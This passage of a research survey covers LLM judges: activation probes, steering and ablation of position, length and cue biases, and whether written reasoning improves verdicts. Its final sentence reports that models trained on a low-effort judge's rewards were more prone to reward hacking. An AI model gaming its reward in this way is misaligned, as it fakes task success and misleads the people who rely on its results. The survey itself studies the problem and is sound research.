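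JudgeBench shows a limit of that account. Its labels depend on whether an answer is objectively correct, and the judges' order-averaged verdicts scored only 0.545. Length could not have consistently misled the judges there, yet they made many mistakes, and probes trained on the correct labels did no better. The most likely reason is that the judges had not worked out which answer was correct, or at least did not represent it in a form that these probes could read. A low surface-confound score does not distinguish a judge whose verdict already expresses what it has worked out from one that has worked out nothing useful.

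The researchers also tried two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, in which people had scored single answers against a rubric. Because the prompt contains only one answer, neither position nor relative length can bias a comparison, so they predicted that an internal read-out would have no advantage. The table gives average correlations with human scores.

| Benchmark | Judges | Written score | Best single layer | Probe |
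|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The prediction held, but the test is weak because nothing correlated with the human scores, not even the judges' own scores. A read-out can't reveal much about where a judgement is lost if there is no sign of a judgement anywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges agreed with people to some extent on a benchmark in Indian languages, so the lack of correlation here may be due to the setup or to the small sample of 80 scores per benchmark.

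This result also appears to conflict with LAGER, which improved single-answer scores by combining layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that internal read-outs help whenever the error arises at the output stage, and that poorly calibrated score probabilities are another such error. That would reconcile the results, but their diagnostic measures only the error associated with length.

### New judges and new benchmarks

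If a probe reads a general signal of quality, it should also work on judges and benchmarks it was not trained on. To test transfer between judges, the researchers trained a lens probe on 49 judges and applied it to the remaining one without using any of that judge's labels. On LLMBar, the probe scored an average of 7.7 points higher than the held-out judge's own verdicts, and it scored higher for 78% of judges. But those verdicts were below chance, so the probe's score was at most about 0.56. The probe scored 0.7 points lower than the verdicts on JudgeBench and 3.1 points lower on RewardBench 2.

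Adding length as an input raised the gains to 32 points on LLMBar and 27 on RewardBench 2. The researchers attribute these larger gains mostly to length and do not use them as evidence about the judges' activations.

Transfer between benchmarks was worse. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. If this loss is relative to the verdict, as in the other transfer results, the probe scored between 0.33 and 0.39. Chance is about 0.5, so the probe must have relied on a feature that goes with better answers on LLMBar and worse answers on RewardBench 2. Length could be that feature if people preferred shorter answers on one benchmark and longer answers on the other. When the researchers trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, the probe beat the verdict only once. Another version, which pooled data from several datasets, transferred with a gain of about 3 points.

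Maiya and colleagues' probes trained without labels transferred far better, perhaps partly because they could not learn one benchmark's association between length and preference. But those probes also used contrast pairs, and none of the datasets in the transfer test was adversarial.

### The same labels spent on other remedies

A developer with a few hundred human labels can use them for things other than training a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave each method the same number of labels and used the lens probe in every comparison.

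| Alternative | Human labels | Original verdict | Alternative | Lens probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-averaging | 256 | 0.568 | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Majority vote of five sampled verdicts | 256 | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.682 |
| Prompt to ignore length and position | 256 | 0.568 | 0.617 | 0.682 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 256 | 0.550 | 0.724 | 0.634 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3,349 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The first three rows show results for six judges on four benchmarks. The probe beat these alternatives by 17 to 21 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but trailed them by 1 to 5 points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. Sampling more verdicts helps little when a judge makes the same mistake each time.

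The equal budget does little to make the comparison with these three methods fair, because none of them learns from labels. Only the probe could learn from the 256 labels that shorter answers tend to win on LLMBar. A stronger test would let the alternatives use the labels too, for instance by fitting a classifier to the judge's verdict probability and the difference in length. If that classifier matched the probe, a developer would not need the activations.

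LoRA learns from the labels, and it beat the probe by an average of 9 points across four judges and three benchmarks. On LLMBar, the verdict scored 0.437, the probe 0.774 and LoRA 0.881. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, LoRA raised accuracy from the verdict's 0.667 to 0.753, while the probe lowered it to 0.592. On JudgeBench, LoRA and the probe both scored 0.537, a point below the verdict.

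Full fine-tuning did worse than the probe in a test of one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, on 590 held-out pairs. Much of the gap came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 0.716 to 0.569. Without those pairs, the fine-tuned judge scored 0.715, compared with 0.690 for the original judge and 0.781 for the probe. The training mainly taught the judge to reply in the required format. The researchers used default settings, and they do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general. The same caution applies to Maiya and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning.

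The results for LoRA and full fine-tuning come from different judges, test pairs and numbers of labels, so they cannot be used to rank the two methods. They suggest that a probe's main practical advantages are its small size and safety from side effects. The probe for Mistral-Small-24B has 41 parameters and takes up 164 bytes, whereas the fine-tuned model has 23.6 billion parameters and takes up 94 gigabytes. A developer can also remove the probe at any time and still have the original judge.

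### Abstaining and labelling training data

A probe can also help a developer decide which verdicts to pass on to a person. The researchers measured the probe's confidence as the distance of its prediction from 0.5, and the judge's confidence as the margin between its verdict probabilities. They scored each measure by how accurate the judgements remain as a developer accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence scored 0.822 and the verdict margin scored 0.431, because the judges' most confident verdicts tended to be wrong. This would happen if their confidence grew with the difference in length. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the verdict margin was slightly better.

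With a target of at least 90% precision, the probe could decide every pair in RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easy RewardBench pairs. On the harder, more subjective benchmarks, it left every pair to human judges.

The researchers then trained small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They took the preference labels from the judge's verdict, the probe or people, and tested each model on held-out pairs with human labels.

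| Benchmark and judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

The researchers count the last row as a tie because another run showed no difference. For the smaller model on LLMBar, probe labels recovered about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. But length alone could account for this result, since a model that had learned only to prefer short answers would score about 0.80 on that benchmark and be of little use elsewhere. Testing the trained models on a length-balanced set would show whether they had learned anything beyond a preference for short answers.

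### Two conflicting results on JudgeBench

The probes that scored about 0.54 on JudgeBench in Mukherjee and Sitaram's work scored much lower than those Girrbach and colleagues trained for *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Girrbach and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 to 0.90 on Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, and 0.79 to 0.80 on Prometheus-v2 7B.

The higher figures are surprising given how hard the benchmark was for earlier judges. *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and reports that GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing on its questions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports scores of 59% to 64% for reward models. A probe that scored 0.90 using the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model, before the model had reasoned in writing, would be identifying correct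 solutions far better than those systems did.

Differences in training data might explain the conflict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on JudgeBench's own labelled pairs, of which there are only a few hundred. Girrbach and colleagues used far more data. For one version of their probes, stronger and weaker models answered about 260,000 prompts. A probe trained on that much data might detect a signal of correctness too weak to find with a few hundred pairs. The choice of models probably does not explain the conflict, because Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges include Phi-4, Qwen3 14B and a 7B Prometheus model.

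The prompts also differed in that Girrbach and colleagues showed the judge one answer at a time, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram showed it both together. Seeing one answer at a time may help the judge assess each one more clearly, but it does not seem to be enough for high accuracy. When Girrbach and colleagues prompted Phi-4 this way and used its expected score or its probability of "yes", accuracy on JudgeBench was only 0.69 and 0.67, respectively.

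A probe trained on answers from stronger and weaker models could also learn to recognise which model wrote each one, but this is an unlikely shortcut on JudgeBench. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), 350 of its pairs come from GPT-4-class models and the other 270 from Claude-3-class models, so telling the two classes apart does not help a probe choose within a pair. The probes trained on Tülu preferences also did just as well as those trained on stronger and weaker models' answers.

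Untrained written scores show the same odd pattern, which is another clue. The table gives Phi-4's accuracy on four of the ten benchmarks that Girrbach and colleagues used, including LFQA, a set of long answers to questions.

| Read-out from Phi-4 | JudgeBench | MT-bench | LFQA | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1–10 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Expected score | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
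| Written score, 1–5 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Probe trained on Tülu | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Shortening the scale from ten points to five raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 22 percentage points and lowered it on UltraFeedback by 14. Most of the other judges show similar changes. A shorter scale produces more ties, and breaking them at random would normally push accuracy towards 0.5. The probe and the written five-point scores both have high accuracy on JudgeBench and MT-bench and low accuracy on LFQA and UltraFeedback, while the other two read-outs show the reverse. Because the written scores share the probe's pattern, training a probe cannot explain it.

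One possible explanation is that some results were listed under the wrong benchmark's name, though this is only an inference from the numbers. Such an error would not change the averages over all ten benchmarks, but it would undermine comparisons on individual ones, including the probe's unusually high accuracy on MT-bench. It would not fully resolve the conflict, because the lowest accuracy for any Phi-4 or Qwen3 14B probe on any benchmark was 0.64, so correcting the names could not lower their accuracy to 0.54.

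The two papers do not establish what causes the difference. Training both kinds of probe on the same data and comparing their predictions for each JudgeBench pair would show whether it comes from the training, the prompts or the reported figures.

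## Where inside the model does a verdict go wrong?

Researchers find out which activations produce a judge's verdict by editing activations while the judge is running and checking whether the verdict changes. This can also help locate an error. If an edit in the middle layers removes a bias, the bias passes through those layers and does not arise only in the final step that turns activations into text.

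### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose a middle layer's vector at the last token of a pairwise prompt has just two numbers. The first is how much better Summary 1 is than Summary 2, and the second is the judge's bias towards whichever summary comes first. The later layers add the two numbers and output "1" if the total is positive and "2" if it is negative.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a pair of summaries gives the activation vector (2, 1), so the total is 3 and the answer is "1". With the summaries swapped, the vector is (−2, 1), so the total is −1 and the answer is "2". Copying the second vector into the first run changes its answer from "1" to "2". This shows that the layer affects the verdict, but not which of the copied numbers mattered.

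Ablation removes a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero. Suppose another pair of summaries gives (−1, 2). Summary 2 is better, but the total is 1, so the judge wrongly answers "1". Setting the second number, the lean towards first place, to zero leaves a total of −1 and changes the answer to "2", so that lean caused the error.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to the vector:

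$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

With $d = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = -1.5$, the vector (−1, 2) becomes (−1, 0.5), and the answer again changes to "2". A researcher can try several values of $\alpha$ to measure how strongly the verdict responds to that direction.

Any large edit inside a real model can disrupt the computation and change the verdict for reasons unrelated to what the edit was meant to test. Researchers therefore compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

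### A rating of 3 and an answer of "No"

Feldhus and colleagues used these tools to study why a judge's assessment of the same text can change with the output format. One example comes from STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A judge that says "Yes" only for ratings of 4 or higher would give both answers, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But people had rated the sentences as very similar, so "No" was the more serious mistake.

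The researchers hypothesize that a model computes one judgement in a shared set of components, called the Latent Evaluator, and that format-specific branches, called Task Formatters, then turn it into a number or a word. If so, the inconsistency could arise in the branches while the judgement stays the same.

The experiments used Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical (the CoLA dataset), whether a hypothesis followed from a premise (MultiNLI), how similar two sentences were (STS-B), how helpful an answer was (RewardBench) and how positive a review was (Yelp). One version of each prompt called for a rating from 1 to 5, and another for a label such as "Yes" or "No".

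For each task, the researchers built between 100 and 500 minimal pairs. These are two prompts with the same template and the same number of tokens but opposite correct ratings, such as a five-star review and a one-star review. They then looked for the connections between components that produce the difference in expected rating. Testing every connection with its own patch would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates on CoLA alone. They therefore estimated each effect as

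$$\text{effect} \approx (s_A - s_B) \cdot g,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the sending component's activations on the two prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how much the expected rating would respond to a small change at the receiving component.

They checked the estimates with real patches. For example, if the two prompts have expected ratings of 4.5 and 1.5, and restoring the top-ranked connections raises the lower rating to 4.2, those connections close 90% of the gap. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections closed nearly all of the gap.

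The Latent Evaluator is the set of connections that are among the most important for both ratings and labels. The analysis of Gemma-3-12B on CoLA covered 17 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step. Three were shared, nine served only ratings and five only labels. The shared heads are in the model's last three layers, while some format-specific heads are as early as layer 6, so the model does not simply judge first and choose a format afterwards. However, most of the shared components in every model tested are feed-forward steps, and the overlap between tasks is concentrated in the middle and late layers.

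The exact connections found also depend on the search method. On ten MultiNLI pairs, the researchers tried ACDC, a slower method that tests each connection with its own patch. Of the connections found by either method, only 2% to 3% were found by both, though this was more than chance. The methods agreed better on which components mattered, with an overlap of 16% to 31%.

### Removing the shared components

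If the Latent Evaluator is specific to judging, removing it should damage judgement more than it damages unrelated abilities. Feldhus and colleagues set the output of its components to zero and tested the models' knowledge. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads and feed-forward steps. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal, with the control result in brackets.

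| Model | Components removed | Clinical questions | True-or-false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78% → 48% (20%) | 82% → 84% (48%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76% → 47% (22%) | 79% → 48% (49%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79% → 18% (56%) | 81% → 80% (77%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88% → 85% (63%) | 87% → 81% (75%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79% → 82% (80%) | 83% → 83% (81%) |

Removing the Latent Evaluator usually did less harm than removing random components. The main exception was Gemma-3-12B, which lost 61 points on clinical questions. The researchers conclude that judgement is separate from knowledge in the other four models.

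That claim is relative, because the shared components also matter for other tasks. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points on clinical questions. Its accuracy at completing simple factual statements, with no options to choose from, fell from 44.7% to 4.7%, about as low as after a random removal. Both Gemma models lost more accuracy on the same test than after random removals.

The evidence about judgement comes from a different kind of ablation. The researchers replaced the activations on the shared connections, one connection after another, with values from the other prompt in the minimal pair. Accuracy held up at first and then collapsed. The collapse is not surprising, because the researchers had selected these connections for their effect on ratings, and the replacement values came from a text that deserved the opposite rating. Setting the same components to zero in both tests would compare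 judgement and knowledge more fairly.

### A direction that raises ratings

The researchers also looked for a direction that represents the judgement. At each shared component, they averaged the difference between activations on high-rated and low-rated prompts, and added twice this average while the model judged a different task. The table gives the mean expected rating before and after steering.

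| Model | Direction from grammar ratings, applied to MultiNLI ratings | Direction from yes/no answers on similarity, applied to similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

A direction learned from grammar ratings raised ratings of logical consistency in every model, but random directions of the same length did not. In a similar test on Gemma-3-12B, the real direction raised the mean from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten random sets lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21.

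Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as a one-dimensional judgement signal shared across tasks. But both prompts in that test asked for a number from 1 to 5, so the direction may represent a high number rather than a favourable judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the standard deviation of the ratings from 1.53 to 0.05, with nearly every item rated close to 5 regardless of its content. The direction learned from yes/no answers, which involve no numbers, mostly failed to raise ratings even on the same task.

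The researchers also tested whether a single dimension of one attention head could serve as a judge. They found the dimension by training on the model's own ratings, without human labels, and compared it with human ratings on three tasks. The ordinary expected rating correlated more strongly with the human ratings than the dimension did in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Both signals came from rating prompts, so the comparison does not show that the dimension would give the same judgement under another format.

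### Moving a judgement from one format to another

In their most direct test of a shared judgement, the researchers copied the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt that the model had rated highly into a label prompt about a text that deserved a negative answer. If both formats use the same signal, the answer should change to the positive label. The table shows how often it did.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
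|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 14.9% | 0% | 25.0%* |
| MultiNLI | 99.1% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | 50.0% | 96.8% | – |
| Reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 7.7%* | 5.3%* | 22.2%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer.

The transfer worked at least 99% of the time on three well-sampled tasks in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, it worked more than half the time in only 2 of 19 combinations, and less than 10% of the time in 11.

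Feldhus and colleagues argue that the judgement reaches the output branches in all these models, but that the transferred pattern does not work in some of those branches. One reason they give is competition between labels. The logit lens showed that Gemma-3-27B's late components spread probability fairly evenly across MultiNLI's three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but concentrated it on one label in the similarity task. This is consistent with the model's results of 0.7% on MultiNLI and 96.8% on the similarity task.

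But the number of labels does not explain the other results. The grammar task has only two labels, yet the transfer never worked on it in Gemma-3-27B. It worked 5.1% of the time on the two-label similarity task in Qwen2.5-14B, and 99.1% of the time on the three-label task in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also suggest that output branches become more selective in larger models, at least for judging reviews and helpfulness. The two Qwen models fit this, but the Gemma models provide little support, because their rates on both tasks were below 8% at both sizes, and the rate on reviews was slightly higher in the larger model.

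The researchers concede that the pattern in the Latent Evaluator may itself be format-specific. The same components could process both kinds of prompt but represent the judgement differently, perhaps as a number in one and as agreement in the other. They think this is less likely because steering works across tasks at the same components, and because the logit lens gives similar tokens for both formats between about 50% and 85% of the way through the model. However, the steering worked only between rating prompts, and they acknowledge that the logit lens does not show what the model uses.

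Their transfer in the opposite direction is relevant to this disagreement. They copied activations from prompts with a confident "Yes" into rating prompts where the model had chosen a rating below 4. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but in all but two combinations, the chosen rating reached 4 or 5 for fewer than 7% of pairs. They had predicted this because the probability is split among five numbers. However, steering the same models with a direction from rating prompts had pushed their ratings close to 5, so this split does not prevent a large shift.

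Even in Qwen2.5-7B, where ratings transferred well to labels, transfer from labels to ratings had little effect. The mean expected rating rose from 1.59 to 1.78 on similarity and fell from 2.29 to 1.65 on grammar. If both formats represented the judgement in the same way, this transfer should have worked better. The results fit an account in which the two formats use many of the same components, but what those components represent depends partly on the format. A more direct test would take cases where the formats disagree, such as the boy and the lake, and check whether the shared components represent the same assessment under both prompts.

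### Interventions on 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked at which layer a model's activations begin to determine its verdict when it compares two answers. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders. At each of ten depths, they copied the residual stream just before the verdict from one run into the other. They looked for the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict in more than half of the pairs.

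Patching worked at a median of 0.58 of the way through the model, or about layer 23 of 40. The logit lens did not match the final verdict until 0.91, or about layer 36. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. These depths are approximate because each judge had only 8 to 12 pairs.

The patch shows when the last token holds enough to determine the verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong. It does not show that a correct judgement exists at 0.58 and that later layers spoil it. The later figure may just mean that the output weights can't read the verdict until then. On adversarial pairs, the lens gave the wrong answer at every depth. The depth at which patching worked also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the judge's verdict.

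The researchers' other interventions targeted particular biases. They ranked attention heads by their effect on position bias and removed the top ones, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%. Removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%, so their effect is not specific to one set of answers. But much of the bias remained, which suggests that other components also contribute to it.

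Removing a direction for length from the residual stream changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges then slightly preferred shorter answers. Their agreement with human labels did not improve.

That result counts against the simple view that a judge has a sound assessment and length bias merely hides it. If that were so, removing the bias should correct the verdict whenever length had outweighed quality. Removing it might not raise agreement overall for several reasons. Corrections on pairs where length misleads could be offset by new errors on pairs where the longer answer is better. The direction might also contain information about quality, or the remaining assessment might be too weak to produce better verdicts.

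The search for these components also showed that direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, can be misleading. This method multiplies each component's output by the final output weights to estimate how much it adds to each possible verdict. Across the 41 judges, its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effect of removing them. Attribution peaked at layer 30 but the measured effect peaked at layer 18, so a researcher who looked only at direct contributions would place the problem too late in the model. The two measures differed mainly because 82% of the biased effect was indirect, with components changing the verdict through what they passed to later components.

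### Steering a judge towards and away from bias

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied how LLM judges score single answers from 1 to 10. They added negative and positive cues that should not affect the score. The negative cues included a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful and a label attributing it to GPT-2. Across seven judges, negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, while positive cues had much less effect.

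One study compared three open-weight judges' activations at the final token with and without each cue. It estimated a bias direction using only cases where the cue had shifted the score substantially. Adding this direction to the activations for an unmodified answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to its original value. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

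The steering result is stronger evidence than the difference in activations alone, because it shows that part of this difference can control the score. Adding a sentence to a prompt is bound to change the activations, so a classifier could detect the negative cues almost perfectly even if they left the score unchanged.

The direction may not be specific to the cue, though. Xu and colleagues used only cases where the score had changed, so their directions could combine a cue with a general signal for a low score. To check, they swapped in the direction for a different bias. Its effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the correct direction's, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than a random direction's. The directions are therefore partly specific to one bias and partly shared across biases. If the shared part is a general signal for a low score, subtracting it would raise the score without improving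 the judge's assessment of the answer.

The experiment is also less informative about where the bias enters. The researchers say the best layers for steering were between 15 and 31, but they used layer 7 for one bias. They chose each layer because it separated biased from unbiased prompts most clearly, not because the bias first affected the score there. They claim only that the directions are sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether judges normally rely on them.

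The directions can still be useful as a warning. A linear classifier on these features predicted which scores a cue would lower by at least one point. On three held-out benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for an LLM given only the text. A developer could use the classifier to send doubtful scores to a person without knowing how the bias arises.

### Early and late errors

These interventions show that position bias, length bias and the influence of irrelevant cues arise inside the model's layers, before it chooses a verdict token. Changing the output format or using verdict probabilities instead of a written score therefore may not remove them.

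The clearest output errors are those that arise after the last layer, such as random sampling, rounding and a forced choice of token. Disagreement between formats belongs only partly in this group. In Qwen2.5-7B, a rating can change a yes/no answer through shared components, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement arises in the output branches. Evidence from the other models is too mixed to rule out that the judgement itself differs between formats.

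The location may also depend on the task. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that when a judge scores one answer against a rubric, patching does not determine the score until the last tenth of the model's layers. So a middle layer may have no settled score to read, which could help explain why the study's read-outs gave no advantage on rubric tasks. This result is harder to reconcile with LAGER, where adding the middle layers' scores often improved agreement with people.

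Reward models help to distinguish errors that come from generating text from errors that come from producing any output, because they return a number instead of a written verdict. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features that respond to an answer's formatting, so a preference for formatting can exist in a model that generates no text. But the final step can lose information even when the output is a number. In the reward models that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied, the correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for a middle layer than for the final score.

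## Does written reasoning obscure a judgement or produce it?

Maiya and colleagues argue that verbose reasoning can obscure a model's judgement, though their baseline verdicts came without any reasoning. Their argument depends on the activations at the end of the prompt already containing the judgement, so that an explanation can only repeat or distort it. But a model may have to write out its reasoning to reach some judgements.

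Written steps can matter because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces its first token. Each token it writes becomes an input for the tokens that follow. Suppose a judge has to check the claim that 347 × 29 = 10,163, which looks as plausible as the correct answer. If the judge writes that 347 × 30 = 10,410, it can subtract 347 to get 10,063 and reject the claim. A large model might do this calculation without writing anything, but a long proof or program can require far more steps.

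If the judgement exists before the model writes its reasoning, a read-out taken at that point should do about as well as one taken afterwards. If writing produces the judgement, the early read-out should do badly and later ones should do better. Each account could be right for some tasks.

### Explanations narrow the verdict probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The explanation made the verdict probabilities more concentrated in every case they measured. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its score probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

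The researchers suggest that the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. If a direct verdict $v$ on a prompt $x$ reflected every explanation $r$ that the model might write, its probability would be

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r).$$

Suppose half of the explanations a model might write would lead it to give a score of 6 with certainty, and the other half a score of 8. If its direct verdict averages over these explanations, the expected score is 7. After writing one explanation, the model gives either 6 or 8, and its output shows no uncertainty. The example shows how an explanation can hide uncertainty without resolving it, although a real model's direct verdict need not match the average over its explanations.

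The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used expected scores for single answers and order-averaged probabilities for pairwise choices.

| Judge | Single answers, with explanation | Single answers, without | Pairwise choice, with explanation | Pairwise choice, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
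| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

For single answers, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with expected scores, but only 1.4 points with written scores. So the explanations did little harm to the score the judge wrote. Most of the harm was to the small differences between probabilities that an expected score can use.

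Explanations helped the three smaller judges choose between two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi think that comparing two answers is harder for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than it hurts by removing information from the probabilities. Without an explanation, Prometheus scored below chance, which suggests that it also had trouble with the format.

In RewardBench's reasoning category, Llama's accuracy without writing an explanation rose from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored single answers, but fell from 78.3% to 64.6% when it chose between two answers. These results do not fit a simple rule that hard problems need written steps. The 81.9% does not show that Llama had checked the solutions, because a judge can sometimes recognise a good solution by how it is written.

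GPT-4o also did worse with intermediate steps when it ranked several answers at once. Its accuracy on RM-Bench was 69.9% when it wrote the ranking directly and 62.4% when it first wrote out a preference for every pair of answers. None of these judges was a specialised reasoning model, and the researchers tried only one prompt for explanations in each setting. The results therefore concern brief explanations, not long attempts to solve a problem.

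### Explanations that fit the verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi note that an explanation written after a verdict depends on the verdict the model happened to choose and does not reflect the probability it gave to other verdicts. They suggest generating a separate explanation for each possible verdict. If a model can argue equally well for each one, its argument for the verdict it chose is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

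An explanation written before the verdict could also justify an answer that the activations already favoured when the model began to write. Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment on unmentioned cues does not settle this, because their prompt asked for the choice before the explanation. A researcher could test it by reading the favoured answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, replacing the model's explanation with one that supports the other answer, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it rarely did, the explanation would have little influence on the verdict.

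### Judges trained to reason

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write a plan for assessing the answers, carry it out and then give a verdict. They sampled many plans and attempts to carry them out from the model, and trained it to prefer those that ended in the correct verdict. The training pairs were synthetic, so the method needed no human labels.

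*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same training data but a different method. Its judges wrote out their reasoning and received a reward only when their verdict was correct. Of the 22,000 pairs of answers, 5,000 were based on maths problems, where the worse answer had the wrong result. For the other 17,000, a model altered a user's instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original instruction.

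The table compares these judges with the untrained Llama models that J1 started from. PPE Correctness contains checkable answers to questions on knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions. PPE Preference contains human votes. On JudgeBench, a judge had to choose correctly in both answer orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench, both orders | PPE Preference |
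|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 32.3% | 56.4% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 53.0% | 30.2% | 55.5% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 42.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 48.6% | 65.9% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2% | 56.6% | 65.6% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% |

The 70-billion-parameter J1 gained 7.2 points on PPE Correctness and 11.4 on JudgeBench, but only 0.4 on human preferences. Its largest gain within PPE Correctness was on maths, from 73.1% to 86.0%. These results fit the idea that written steps mainly help with answers a judge can check. J1's reasoning also often included its own solution, which it then compared with the two answers. The smaller J1's results fit this idea less well, because it gained almost as much on preferences as on PPE Correctness.

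These gains cannot all be credited to reasoning. Training taught the models to judge as well as to reason, and the maths problems in the training data may have helped with the maths questions in the test. The untrained models may also have written some reasoning of their own. The training also did not remove position bias. J1 70B changed its verdict on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

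In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by using the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. They tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little in safety and knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy.

Their case studies suggest that reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when surface cues already made the better answer clear, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. The researchers also trained a small model to decide, from the text of each pair, whether the judge should reason. On pairs like those in its training data, this matched and often beat reasoning every time while using about half the compute, so many verdicts did not need the written steps.

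Other results are mixed. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that reasoning usually improved judgements of legal answers, and that the language of the reasoning made no consistent difference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges trained on longer reasoning agreed more often with a stronger model, even on tasks without checkable answers. The stronger model also reasoned before its verdicts, so this agreement may partly reflect a shared way of reasoning. The paper also found that models trained on rewards from a low-effort judge were more prone to reward hacking, or earning high rewards without doing the task better.

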